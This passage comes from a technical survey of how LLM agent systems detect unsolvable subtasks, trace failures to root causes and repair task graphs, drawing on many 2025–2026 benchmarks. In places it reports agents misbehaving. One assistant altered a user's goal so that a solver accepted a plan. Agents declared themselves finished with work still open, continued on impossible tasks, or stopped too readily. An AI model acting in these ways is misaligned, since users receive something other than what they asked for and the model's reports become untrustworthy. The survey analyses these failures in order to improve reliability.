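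In one test, the user asked for a product 2 mm deep, made at station 15. The drilling module accepts only depths of 5 to 10 mm, and the available station was number 3. The assistant found both conflicts and proposed a depth of 5 mm and a matching station number. The new depth makes the request feasible but changes the product. Only the user can tell whether a 5 mm product is useful, which is a good reason to require their approval.

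The same request produced a worse proposal in two of five repetitions. The assistant set the destination of a transport step to the station where the product already was. The constraints no longer conflicted, so the solver returned a valid plan, but that plan left out the transport the user wanted. The solver could not catch this because it checks plans against the encoded goal, which the assistant had changed.

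The assistant gave fully satisfactory diagnoses in three of four unsolvable cases. It reached a plan after approved changes in all five cases that tested repair, though one needed two rounds because the second conflict appeared only after the first repair. Fixing a reported conflict therefore doesn't guarantee that the subtask is solvable. Vieira da Silva and colleagues counted a repair as successful if the change went through and the solver then found a plan. A plan that dropped the transport step would also meet that standard, so the perfect score is weak evidence that users got what they asked for.

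### FeasiGen

Few agent tasks come with a formal model, so a test of whether agents recognise unsolvable ones needs another source of tasks. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made them automatically by taking away tools. Their method, FeasiGen, starts from four existing benchmarks in which each task has a fixed list of tools. It then has three steps:

1. Three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) attempt each task, and FeasiGen keeps the successful runs.
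2. It finds the tools that appear in every successful run, and treats these as critical.
3. It removes the critical tools from the list and gives the task to the agent under test.

If every successful run of the supplier report called the same currency converter, FeasiGen would remove the converter. The method produced 1,036 tasks from 2,327 original ones.

A tool that appears in every successful run isn't necessarily indispensable, because all three models may have chosen it when another would have worked. Cheng and colleagues therefore had two people check 283 of the tasks, and they confirmed that 94.7% were unsolvable. Eight of the 15 exceptions still had a tool that could do the same job. In one, FeasiGen had removed a dictionary but left an encyclopedia and a search engine. In two other exceptions, the request already contained the information that the missing tool would have looked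 up. If the same rate holds for all 1,036 tasks, about 55 are solvable, and a model that continued on those may have been right to do so.

The account of how the tasks were chosen also has a puzzle in it. Cheng and colleagues say they kept only tasks that all three models completed. One of the four benchmarks is τ-bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines. GPT-5.5 completed 19.4% of its 165 original tasks in the main evaluation, or about 32, yet FeasiGen drew 107 unsolvable tasks from it. The runs used for selection may have had different conditions or a looser standard of success. The human check gives some reassurance here, because it judged the finished tasks directly. (It covered only 30 from τ-bench, of which 28 passed.)

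The main measure is the false continue rate:

false continue rate = (unsolvable tasks on which the agent continued) / (all unsolvable tasks)

Every agent had instructions to check before acting whether its tools were sufficient. If they weren't, it had to reply with the word STOP and name the missing tool. The instructions also prohibited answering from memory and improvising with unrelated tools. These instructions probably helped, as a similar warning did in ToolMaze.

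Even so, single agents kept working on many of the unsolvable tasks, from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. On the tasks from τ-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued in 99.1% of cases. Larger models were not clearly better. The largest Qwen3.5 model did best in its family, but the 27-billion-parameter model beat those with 35 and 122 billion. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had a rate 29.3 percentage points higher than the 70-billion version.

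Cheng and colleagues also tested eight pairs in which one model planned and another executed. The pairs continued on only 2.6% to 19.6% of the unsolvable tasks. Averaging the published rates gives 49.4% for the nine single agents and 11.9% for the eight pairs. The pairs use only four of the nine models, and those four average 40.1% alone. The paper reports the averages as 54.6% and 17.5%, but the first figure is the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone, and the second is the rate for one pair, with GPT-5.5 as planner and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as executor.

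| Model | False continue rate alone | False continue rate as planner in a pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6% to 17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8% to 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2.6% to 4.1% |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner has to list the required capabilities before any agent calls a tool, so missing ones show up early. That's plausible, and it would favour systems that write a task graph first. But the two models that did worst alone did best as planners, and they may have done so by stopping too readily, since a planner that stopped on every task would score 0%, the best possible result.

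The experiment can't separate these explanations because the pairs ran only on unsolvable tasks. The appendices give each pair a combined score for solvable and unsolvable tasks, but the solvable part comes from the executor's earlier runs as a single agent. For single agents, a wrongful stop counts as a failure on the original task, just as a wrong attempt does. Cheng and colleagues report no separate rate of wrongful stops for any system.

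When single agents continued on an unsolvable task, they used 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens as when they stopped. GPT-5.5, for instance, averaged 6,000 tokens when it continued and 1,300 when it stopped. The two averages come from different tasks, and the tasks on which agents continued may have been longer, so the ratio doesn't measure how many tokens stopping would have saved on a given task.

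The paper also argues that models "correctly completed" many unsolvable tasks, perhaps by recalling the benchmarks from memory. But for every model and benchmark, its count of correct completions equals the number of tasks on which the model continued. If those counts were right, no agent that continued ever got a task wrong, yet the paper also reports how many tokens those failures used. The counts are therefore not evidence that the models completed tasks correctly.

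FeasiGen's biggest limitation for replanning is its timing. The agent must judge feasibility before execution, when it can compare the request with a list of tools. S4 would pass that check because the agent has the browser that the subtask requires, but the login page appears only after the agent starts work.

### Stopping too early and stopping too late

A test of when agents stop needs both solvable and unsolvable tasks. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. One task in each pair is solvable, and the other differs by a single change that should make the agent refuse or ask a question, such as a missing tool, a tool that fails during the run, or two records that disagree. An agent scores only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

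The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the sound tasks and held back correctly on 59.1% of the others. Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same as Gemini, but it held back correctly more often (79.0% against 65.4%) and completed fewer of the sound tasks (76.5% against 90.5%).

Unlike FeasiGen, these tasks include problems that agents discover midway. The models averaged 67% on pairs with a missing tool and about 56% on pairs where a tool failed during the run. Gemini fell from 96.7% to 49.2%, but GPT-5.5 scored about the same on both. Liu and colleagues found that, across all eight kinds of problem, the kind predicted difficulty better than when the problem appeared. In 74% of the cases where agents wrongly carried on after a problem emerged during the run, they had already received the evidence. More checks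 wouldn't have helped those agents unless something also forced them to act on the result.

The order of actions also affects how much harm a late stop does. Some agents in *AgentAbstain* had to cancel a flight and book another. They cancelled first, then discovered that they couldn't make the new booking. In the supplier report, an agent that gives up on S4 does little harm, but one that sends the email and then reports that C's price was missing leaves the user with a mistake to correct.

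An instruction to quit can make agents more cautious. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 144 risky scenarios in which the user's request left out something important. In one, the user wants to move all their Bitcoin to an address in a note, but the note contains two. Telling agents they were allowed to quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm, or needed more information to act safely, raised it by 0.40. Average helpfulness fell by just 0.03.

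The effect varied widely by model. Under the stricter instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the scenarios and more than doubled its safety score, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit. GPT-4o lost 0.31 points of helpfulness, so the small average loss understates the loss for some models. The scenarios test risk and ambiguity, and most aren't unsolvable in the sense used here, because the user could supply the missing detail. They were also all chosen to be risky, so the results can't show how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon ordinary work.

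Agents that stop too early often declare the task finished rather than impossible. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long cases as advocates for patients, recorded 1,053 incomplete runs. In 744 of them, the agent declared itself finished while required work was still open, and only 219 reached the action limit. *SkillHorizon* (2026) found a similar pattern on long office tasks. When Gemini 3.8 Flash failed the longest ones, it typically had 96.1% of its allowance left. A bigger budget would not help these runs. The orchestrator would have to check the output against the subtask's requirements, because the agent reports the work as complete.

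Agents that run out of budget tend to make the opposite mistake and keep judging the task feasible. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) recorded runs by five models on puzzles, web research, programming and warehouse management. It then showed each model its own run up to a given turn and asked how much more it would need to spend, or whether success within the budget was impossible. On runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

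Stopping at the first "impossible" estimate would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, but lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Lin and colleagues calculated these figures from recordings, so they don't show how agents would behave if they had to make the estimates while working.

A separate monitor could make the decision instead. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to predict failure from a coding agent's three most recent actions and their results. The monitor gives each run a failure score at regular intervals and stops the run if the score reaches a threshold. They set the threshold on earlier successful runs, so that the monitor would have stopped at most 5% of them.

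On one benchmark, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the monitor preserved 99.0% of successful runs but caught only 5.0% of failing ones. On a more expensive benchmark with the same agent, it ended 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded, preserving 72.2% instead of the intended 95%. It still lowered the cost per solved task by 24.2%, because the runs it stopped were expensive. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much the user loses when a task goes unsolved, which cost per solved task does not include.

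It's also unclear what such a monitor detects. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 147,002 coding-agent runs, many of them repeated attempts at the same task. Their predictors had some success at telling hard tasks from easy ones. But when the predictors compared a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, 20,000 tokens into each, they picked the successful one only about half the time.

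A prediction about the task is somewhat useful for deciding whether to give up on it, although a hard task may still be solvable. It doesn't help an orchestrator decide whether to abandon one attempt and start another. In simulations with a fixed token limit, letting the agent continue solved more tasks than restarting, at a lower average cost, in 216 of 224 settings. The simulated restarts discarded everything the agent had learned in the first attempt. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a test from *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) in which restarting from nothing left the success rate almost unchanged, at 66.8% against 66.6%, while a restart that kept the first attempt's code edits raised it to 71.8%.

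## How far a failure spreads and where it began

Suppose the system has abandoned S4. Before it changes the plan, it has to determine which other subtasks the missing price affects and whether the failure started at S4. It can mostly answer the first question by following the arrows forward from S4. To answer the second, it has to follow them backward, which is much harder.

### The downstream footprint

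The downstream footprint of a failed subtask is that subtask and every subtask that depends on it, directly or indirectly. When S4 fails, the orchestrator starts the footprint with S4, adds every subtask that an arrow from S4 leads to, and repeats this from each new subtask until there are none left to add. S4 leads to S6, S6 to S7, and S7 to S8, so the footprint is these four of the eight subtasks.

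If a set B of subtasks fails, the footprint is

I(B) = B ∪ { v : a path leads from some u in B to v }

A subtask that depends on several failed subtasks counts only once. If supplier B's site also goes down, S3 and S4 have a combined footprint of five subtasks, even though each has a footprint of four on its own.

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) calls this set the validation footprint and treats it as a worst case. If a public catalogue lists C's price, S6 can use that number, and S6, S7 and S8 can run as planned. The failure then affects one subtask instead of four. But the substitute has to match the original in every respect that matters later. If the catalogue price excludes tax and the other two prices include it, S6 will still run, but the table will be wrong.

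The footprint is an upper bound only if the graph contains every dependency. For example, S2, S3 and S4 might share a limit on browser calls. If an agent used up that limit retrying C's login page, S3 could be unable to fetch B's price, even though no arrow leads from S4 to S3.

### The average footprint

Tewari also derives the average footprint when one subtask fails and every subtask is equally likely to be the one. Let n be the number of subtasks, and let R be the number of ordered pairs (u, v) in which a path leads from u to v. Each subtask's footprint contains the subtask itself and one more subtask for every such pair that starts with it. The n footprints therefore add up to n + R, and dividing by n gives

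average footprint = 1 + R/n

In the supplier report, S1 leads to six other subtasks. S2, S3, S4 and S5 lead to three each, S6 leads to two, S7 to one and S8 to none. So R = 6 + 12 + 2 + 1 = 21, and the average is 1 + 21/8 = 3.625.

| Plan with eight subtasks | R | Average footprint |
|---|---|---|
| Eight independent subtasks | 0 | 1 |
| Two separate chains of four | 12 | 2.5 |
| The supplier report | 21 | 3.625 |
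| One chain of eight | 28 | 4.5 |

A single chain is the worst case. Because the graph has no loops, a path can join two subtasks in only one direction, so R is at most n(n − 1)/2 and the average is at most (n + 1)/2. The supplier report is closer to one chain than to two because everything passes through S6, even though three agents fetch prices in parallel.

Assuming that all subtasks are equally likely to fail is convenient but unrealistic. S2, S3, S4 and S5 rely on outside services, so they probably fail more often than S7, which only writes a table. Each of them has a footprint of 4, so the average would also be 4 if only they could fail.

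A failure's footprint also depends on how finely the planner divides the work. Suppose the planner replaces S6 with three subtasks, one to convert each price. S4's footprint is still four subtasks (itself, the conversion of C's price, the table and the email), but the plan now has ten subtasks, and the other two conversions can go ahead if S4 fails. The average footprint falls from 45% of the plan to 39%.

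When S4 fails, S1, S2, S3 and S5 are already complete, so the failure's footprint (S4, S6, S7 and S8) is the whole remaining plan. Tewari measures damage as a share of the remaining plan and uses it to choose between repair and replanning. This failure scores 4/4, the highest possible value. A new plan can still reuse the four completed outputs, and S6, S7 and S8 have no work to redo because they had not started.

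A failure with the same footprint takes much more work to repair when it goes unnoticed. If someone discovers after S8 that A's price was wrong, the system has to convert the prices again, rewrite the table and send a correction.

### The step that failed and the root cause

Suppose the workflow retrieves C's price successfully, but the agent on S2 copies the price of the wrong product from A's page. The output is a positive number with a currency code, so the orchestrator marks S2 as completed. S6 converts the number correctly and S7 puts it in the table. A check before S8 then finds that A's price is fifty times the other two and rejects the table.

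Step S7 failed, but running it again would produce the same table. The root cause is S2, the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define this formally for teams in which one agent acts at a time. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake at step t and replace it with a correct action. Leave the steps before t unchanged, and let the steps after t follow correctly from the new action. Call the resulting run τ′. The mistake is a *decisive error* if

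Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest is the root cause.

Under this definition, S2 is the root cause in the example, but the definition can give odd results when subtasks run in parallel. Suppose the exchange rate from S5 is also wrong, and S2 finished before S5. Correcting S2 makes the run succeed, because the definition treats the later steps as corrected too. Correcting S5 doesn't, because A's price is still wrong, so S2 is the root cause. If S5 had finished first, it would be the root cause, although neither subtask depends on the other. The planner has to fix both to get a correct table. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites several studies that object to labelling a single step for similar reasons.

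Some failures have no root cause in this sense. If C does not publish its price anywhere and nobody can supply a password, no agent made a mistake, and correcting a step would not have revealed the price.

### How often a wrong value reaches the answer

The footprint contains every subtask that a wrong value could affect. Whether the value does damage depends partly on whether a later agent notices it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026; first published as AgentProp-Bench) tested this by running the same tasks twice. In the second run, the software replaced one argument in the agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid value before the call ran. An agent that asked for the weather in London might receive the weather in Manchester.

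Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the replacement raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. Many agents in this test never made a working call, so there was often nothing for the wrong value to spoil. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and none was malformed, wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. About two thirds of the tasks that these agents otherwise got right came out wrong. (Gurram selected these pairs by what happened after the replacement, so the larger increase describes this group and isn't a clean estimate of cause and effect.)

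The replacement turned 286 correct answers into wrong ones. In 157 of these cases, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. Its original request had been correct in 152 of those 157, so it could have caught the error by comparing the reply with that request. An agent on S6 would have less chance of catching A's wrong price, because it receives the price without the page it came from.

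Gurram's results also show that propagation is easy to mismeasure. When three language models judged the same pairs of runs, they found an increase of only 2.5 points. Their reference texts described each task without giving the correct answer, so the judges could not tell whether a temperature was right. Gurram withdrew an earlier propagation probability estimate of about 0.62 after finding that the old scoring method did not measure propagation. The new figures come from simulated tools and older models such as GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini, and the error was always in the first call. They are good evidence that a single wrong value often survives, but they don't establish the rate for the models of late 2026.

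### Following the dependencies backwards

With stored outputs and a task graph, a root cause can be found by tracing the error back to a subtask whose output is wrong although all its inputs are right. In the example, the table from S7 is wrong, but so is its input from S6. S6 converted its inputs correctly, but one of them, A's price from S2, was already wrong. S2 received the correct supplier from S1, so the error began at S2.

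The graph limits how many subtasks the system has to check. If S4 fails, the only upstream subtask to check is S1. If S7 fails, the system has to check S1 to S6, so the graph rules out very little. Judging whether each output is right is still as hard as it was the first time.

The mistake may also be in the plan itself. A planner that splits a request in stages can record each split, and the system can trace this refinement history after a failure. Suppose the planner first decided to get each price from the supplier's own site, then split that work into S2, S3 and S4. S1's list is correct and the agent on S4 followed its instruction, so checking inputs and outputs turns up no mistake. The system can instead trace the splits back to the decision to use only the suppliers' own sites. The planner can then reconsider that decision and allow prices from a catalogue as well.

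Household robots make the search easier because their planners can use lists of what each action needs and changes, as STRIPS did. Shen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *SDA-PLANNER*, use an LLM to write these lists. Picking up an object, for example, requires the robot to be near it with an empty hand, and changes what the robot is holding. When an action fails, the system checks each required state against the actions that have already run. If all of them hold, it blames the environment and plans new steps from that point. Otherwise, it usually looks for the source of the error:

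t_source = the latest step before the failure at which the required state stopped being true

In one example, the robot fails to pick up a tomato at step 7 because it is still holding a pan it picked up at step 3, so step 3 is the source of the failure. The system marks steps 2 to 8 for rewriting, from the search for the pan to the last step in that stretch that involves the pan or the tomato. If the robot only needs to move closer to an object, the system inserts the missing step without looking for a source.

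This method works when an earlier action broke something. It would not help much with S4, where the missing state, being logged in to C's site, was never true. In such cases the formula defaults to step 1. The method also relies on a record of what each action should have done. If the robot had dropped the pan without noticing, the record would still show the pan in its hand.

On ALFRED, a benchmark of chores in simulated homes, SDA-Planner completed 41.3% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini. A planner that wrote a whole new plan after each error completed 39.3%, and one that replanned from the current step completed 35.7%. Shen and colleagues reset the home by hand for the planner that wrote whole new plans, an advantage a real robot would not have. The two-point gap may therefore understate the benefit of tracing the error, but these figures measure the whole system and don't show how often the tracing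 found the right step.

Most LLM agents leave a transcript without any list of preconditions. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, reconstruct the dependencies from that transcript after a run has failed:

1. A model works out the log's conventions, such as how tool results follow tool calls, and ordinary code links the matching steps.
2. The model adds links where a step uses earlier content, such as a number that goes into a calculation.
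3. It flags steps that may have broken a requirement, then traces where their errors came from and what later steps did with them.
4. A final call to the model compares the candidates. For each plausible cause, it considers whether a correct action was possible at that point and whether that action would have saved the run.

If a log is too long, the model reads one segment in full with summaries of the others. In one example, a team had to count the films that two rankings had in common. A browsing agent retrieved a table at step 12, an assistant compared the rankings at step 16, and the team answered "five" instead of six at step 19. The table correctly put *Demon Slayer* tenth, but the assistant left it out and included the film just below it. DeFA attributed the error to step 16 because the input to that step was right but the output was wrong.

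### Repairing the core of a failure

If errors grow as they pass from step to step, the most obviously wrong output may appear many steps after the one where the failure began. *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom* (Song and Cai, 2027), due at the AAMAS conference in May 2027, proposes ReCore, a method for finding the connected group of steps that drives this growth.

They track two kinds of error: errors in the steps themselves (X) and errors in the dependencies between steps (A), such as using the wrong observation for a decision. Each kind can increase the other. In every round, the errors multiply by a matrix

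B = [ L_X  L_A ; M_X  M_A ]

L_X and M_A describe how each kind of error feeds itself, while L_A and M_X describe how each feeds the other. The long-run growth factor per round is the matrix's spectral radius:

ρ(B) = ( L_X + M_A + √((L_X − M_A)² + 4·L_A·M_X) ) / 2

Errors die out if ρ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. Suppose L_X and M_A are both 0.9. If the two kinds of error don't interact, they shrink by a tenth each round. But if L_A and M_X are both 0.2, ρ is 1.1 and errors grow by a tenth each round.

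ReCore starts from several steps with large errors in strongly connected parts of the graph. It grows a region around each one, favouring neighbours whose repair would lower ρ, and removes any step that doesn't help. It then gives the best region to an LLM, which names the step where the error began.

Song and Cai tested this on 50 simulated graphs with 22 to 30 nodes each. They put errors into upstream nodes and let them spread along the arrows. To simulate a repair, they set the errors in the chosen nodes to zero and continued the run.

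| Nodes repaired | Average number | Overlap with the corrupted nodes | Reduction in ρ | Error after 32 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The node with the largest error | 1.0 | 0.144 | 0.22 | 185.2 |
| Its neighbourhood, up to two arrows away | 18.3 | 0.362 | 1.81 | 92.8 |
| A downstream trail of errors | 7.3 | 0.871 | 1.26 | 61.1 |
| ReCore's region | 8.3 | 0.845 | 1.95 | 6.3 |
| All the corrupted nodes, and no others | 8.1 | 1.000 | 1.32 | 0.0 |

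The first row supports the paper's title, because repairing the worst symptom left most of the problem in place. But the reduction in ρ is a poor measure of success. Repairing the two-arrow neighbourhood lowered ρ more than repairing exactly the corrupted nodes did, yet it left a great deal of error behind, while repairing the corrupted nodes removed all of it.

A smaller region also helped the LLM find the source. With ReCore's region, GPT-4o-mini named the right node in 50% of 150 trials, using 855 tokens on average. With the full graph, it did so in 24%, using 2,157 tokens. In a separate comparison on 200 instances, ReCore and an LLM that read the full plan both recovered 62.5%, but ReCore used 2,278 tokens per recovery and the LLM used 17,371. A much simpler method, repairing the three nodes with the largest errors, recovered 62.0% and used 968 tokens per recovery, although it removed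 less of the error downstream (47% against 60%).

ReCore is hard to use on something like the supplier report mainly because it was designed around a measured error for every node, and a wrong price doesn't come with a number for how wrong it is. Song and Cai tried a version without these measurements on 30 real agent logs. The region it identified averaged 2.1 steps and contained the mistaken step 80% of the time. The logs had at most ten steps each, so a random choice of two steps would have succeeded about 40% of the time.

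### How well models find the cause

Those logs came from Who&When, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues introduced alongside their definition of a decisive error. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, including Magentic-One. Three experts spent 84 hours identifying the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these through discussion, so the labels involve some judgement.

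Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the logs in three ways. It named the agent at fault most accurately (53.5%) when it read the whole log at once, and the mistaken step most accurately (14.2%) when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first one it judged to be a mistake. Repeatedly choosing the half of the log it thought contained the mistake fell between the two on both measures. On the short logs, when GPT-4o didn't have the correct answer to the task, step-by-step reading identified the mistaken step 15.3% of the time, compared with 19.1% for a random guess. On logs with more than 90 steps, all three methods found almost none of the mistaken steps.

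Deng and colleagues' DeFA has the best results so far on the full benchmark. The table compares its strongest run, which used the model GLM-5.2, with the three original methods and ErrorProbe. Of the earlier methods run with GLM-5.2, ErrorProbe was the best at finding the exact step.

| Method | Correct agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
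| One step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Repeated halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| ErrorProbe | 59.8% | 43.5% | 65.2% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

The original methods do better with GLM-5.2 than they did with GPT-4o, so newer models account for part of the improvement since 2025. DeFA finds the exact step much more often than the other methods, but gets within three steps only slightly more often. For replanning, finding the right subtask often matters more than finding the right line of the log, and one subtask may take many steps, so a near miss could be good enough. But three steps either way covers most of a ten-step log, so the last column is a lenient test.

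*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to rank steps by the internal activations of a language model processing the log, instead of asking the model for a verdict. On the two parts of Who&When, it reports gains of 5.65 and 9.19 percentage points over the strongest method it was compared with. The method requires access to the model's internals, which companies don't usually provide for closed models.

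Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark with an error deliberately inserted into each run. On 300 of its text logs, DeFA found the exact step in 80.3%, and it named the correct agent in 85.4% of the 89 logs that tested this. These scores are weaker evidence of an ability to trace failures than they look, because the inserted errors can be found without tracing. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports that a simple word-based classifier found the inserted error in 95% of runs from one agent system and 100% from another, even though it was trained to read each step's reasoning separately and could not trace anything from one step to another.

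In the second system, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped and scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models lost 31 to 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which weren't trained on these runs, lost at most 9 points. DeFA doesn't train on the benchmark's labels either, so it may not have used this shortcut. But a high score on these runs doesn't prove that a method traced the error.

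The same audit included AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes inserted errors with natural ones, which agents made on their own. The word-based classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found 54.5% of the natural ones. That 54.5% is based on only 55 failures, but it is close to DeFA's 52.7% on Who&When, where the failures were also natural.

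*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tests parallel work, which adds a difficulty missing from logs in which one agent acts at a time. In its 10,626 test cases, agents make several tool calls at once, and errors can spread between dependent branches. More than ten models had trouble with errors that spread over several turns and with replanning precisely.

A planner that changes only the blamed subtask will often leave the original error in place if the diagnosis is right only about half the time. It can reduce this risk by checking that subtask's inputs against their sources before it edits the graph. For A's price, this means opening the supplier's page again, which is much less trouble than sending a second wrong table.

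## The edits that repair a task graph

Once the planner has identified what failed and a likely cause, it can change the plan. A fixed list of repair operators limits the edits the planner can make, but lets ordinary software check each one before the plan runs again.

Mallick and colleagues give Kaer's planner seven operators.

| Operator | Effect |
|---|---|
| Re-execute | Runs the subtask again, unchanged |
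| Revise directive | Gives the subtask a new instruction |
| Rescope | Changes the capabilities the agent may use |
| Reassign | Gives the subtask to another agent and keeps its arrows |
| Insert | Adds a subtask, which can use earlier outputs but has no arrow leading out of it yet |
| Prune | Removes a subtask, so any subtask that needed its output loses that input |
| Rewire | Adds or removes one arrow |

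Only insert, prune and rewire change the shape of the graph. Kaer runs its subtasks one at a time from a numbered list, but it records which outputs each subtask needs, so the same operators work on a graph. The orchestrator tries a repair on a copy of the plan and replaces the original only if the copy passes a set of checks.

### Five repairs for S4

Before any repair, S4 has one arrow in, from S1, and one arrow out, to S6. S6 also needs the outputs of S2, S3 and S5.

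| Repair | Operators | Arrows around S4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Try C's site again | Re-execute S4 | S1 → S4 → S6 |
| Look in a public catalogue | Revise S4's instruction, and rescope it if the agent lacks the right search tool | S1 → S4 → S6 |
| Use an agent that can read the company's past orders | Reassign S4 | S1 → S4 → S6 |
| Ask the user for a password | Insert a new subtask N, then rewire it to S4 | S1 → N → S4 → S6, and S1 → S4 |
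| Leave C out | Prune S4 | None |

When access is refused, as with C's login page, Kaer suggests first giving a new instruction that names another route or an archived copy, then changing the capabilities, then switching to another agent, and finally inserting a subtask that gets the material some other way. It doesn't suggest retrying or pruning, but the planner is free to ignore these suggestions.

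Reassigning S4 to a new agent leaves the graph unchanged but loses information. A failing agent in Kaer writes a progress report on what it established, what it ruled out and where it stopped. The orchestrator returns this report only if the same agent gets the subtask again. A new agent starts without it and may go straight to the login page.

Asking for a password takes two edits, inserting N and adding an arrow from N to S4, because S4 needs N's answer. Kaer would reject the insertion alone because it requires the output of every subtask except the last to be used by a later subtask.

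Pruning S4 takes C's price away from S6. S6 still has the prices of A and B and the exchange rate, so it can run, but its instruction still asks for three conversions and S7's still asks for three rows. Neither agent has the user's request. The agent on S6 might report a missing input, which is a new failure, or it might invent a price. The planner should therefore revise both instructions in the same repair and have S7 state that C's price is missing. (The user may still have no use for a table of two suppliers.)

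Kaer's operators can change only the failed subtask and later ones, which makes an earlier root cause awkward to repair. Suppose the agent on S6 finds that A's price belongs to the wrong product. S2 has completed, so the planner can't run it again. Kaer suggests inserting a new subtask that finds the price again and passing its output to S6. The rule against unused outputs, read literally, also covers S2, so the planner can't simply disconnect the old price. It could give the old price to the new subtask to check against A's page.

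### When an edit is valid

Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GraSP*, tie each edit to a condition. Their system builds its graph from skills, which are stored routines such as picking up an object. Each step has a STRIPS-style list of requirements and effects, and comes with a test of whether it worked. Let need(v) be the facts that later steps rely on step v to provide. The five operators are:

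- **Rebind** changes the inputs to the failed step. It applies when the skill is right and the inputs are wrong, such as an incorrect web address for C.
- **Insert prerequisite** adds steps that make the failed step's missing requirements true.
- **Substitute** replaces the skill. The new skill's effects must include everything in need(v).
- **Rewire** changes arrows near the failed step.
- **Bypass** skips the step. The current state must already satisfy need(v).

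Bypass would apply to S4 if the user had pasted C's price into the request, but not if the price can't be found. None of the five operators lets the planner drop something that a later step still needs, so leaving C out would require a new plan. Kaer's prune doesn't have this restriction. GraSP's rule suits household chores, where a partly achieved goal is usually useless, but a user who wants prices may prefer two to none.

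Rewiring also depends on the kind of arrow. GraSP treats an arrow as hard if it carries an output or a required fact, and the planner can remove a hard arrow only with proof that it is obsolete. Arrows that only express a preferred order are soft, and the planner can change them freely.

In one example, an agent has to heat a potato and put it on a countertop. It finds the potato and picks it up, but the heating step fails because the microwave is closed. The graph lists an open microwave as a requirement for that step, so the system inserts a step to open it. The completed steps stay unchanged, and the heating works on the second attempt.

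### Checks on the edited graph

An edit can fix one subtask but break other parts of the plan, so the system should check the whole edited graph for loops, inputs without a source, damage to completed work, and a final output that no longer covers the request.

Loops are easy to create by accident. Suppose the planner inserts a subtask N to estimate C's price from the converted prices of A and B. N needs S6's output, S6 needs S4's, and S4 now needs N's, so none of them can start. Kaer avoids loops by letting a subtask depend only on subtasks listed before it.

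Checking inputs takes more work. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system that traces every input of a proposed subtask to a value in the request, a result that has passed its checks, or the planned output of another subtask. If an input has no source, the system adds a subtask to produce it and traces that subtask's inputs too. It rejects a repair that needs a result the repair is still trying to construct. Kaer's conditions cover what agents may do, where outputs may go and whether later subtasks use them, but not whether a subtask has all its inputs, so Kaer would accept a repair that removes S4 and leaves S6's instruction unchanged.

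Systems handle completed work differently. Kaer never changes it, while Dittany reuses a result only if it meets the conditions of its new use. If C's catalogue price excludes tax, for instance, Dittany can produce A's and B's prices again and recheck any completed subtask that relied on them. This is more flexible than Kaer's rule, but it works only if someone has written a condition about tax.

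Coverage of the request is the hardest of the four to check, because the graph doesn't contain the request. Kaer's rule against unused outputs exempts the last subtask, so if the planner pruned S8, the plan would still pass even though it would end with a finished table that nobody sends. Dittany instead has a model extract the user's requirements at the start, attaches checks to the results that must meet them, and tests the final answer.

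Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a seven-day trip for five people on a budget of $3,000. The plan combines $2,880 of lodging with $720 of transport. Both records are valid, but together they are $600 over budget, which only a check on the combination can catch. If the transport stays, lodging can cost at most $2,280, and no option already found is both cheap enough and suitable for a family. Choosing again from the same list can't help, so the system adds a subtask to search for more lodging. It finds a combination at $1,980. The revised trip costs $2,700 and keeps the original route and transport.

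### How much of the graph a repair may change

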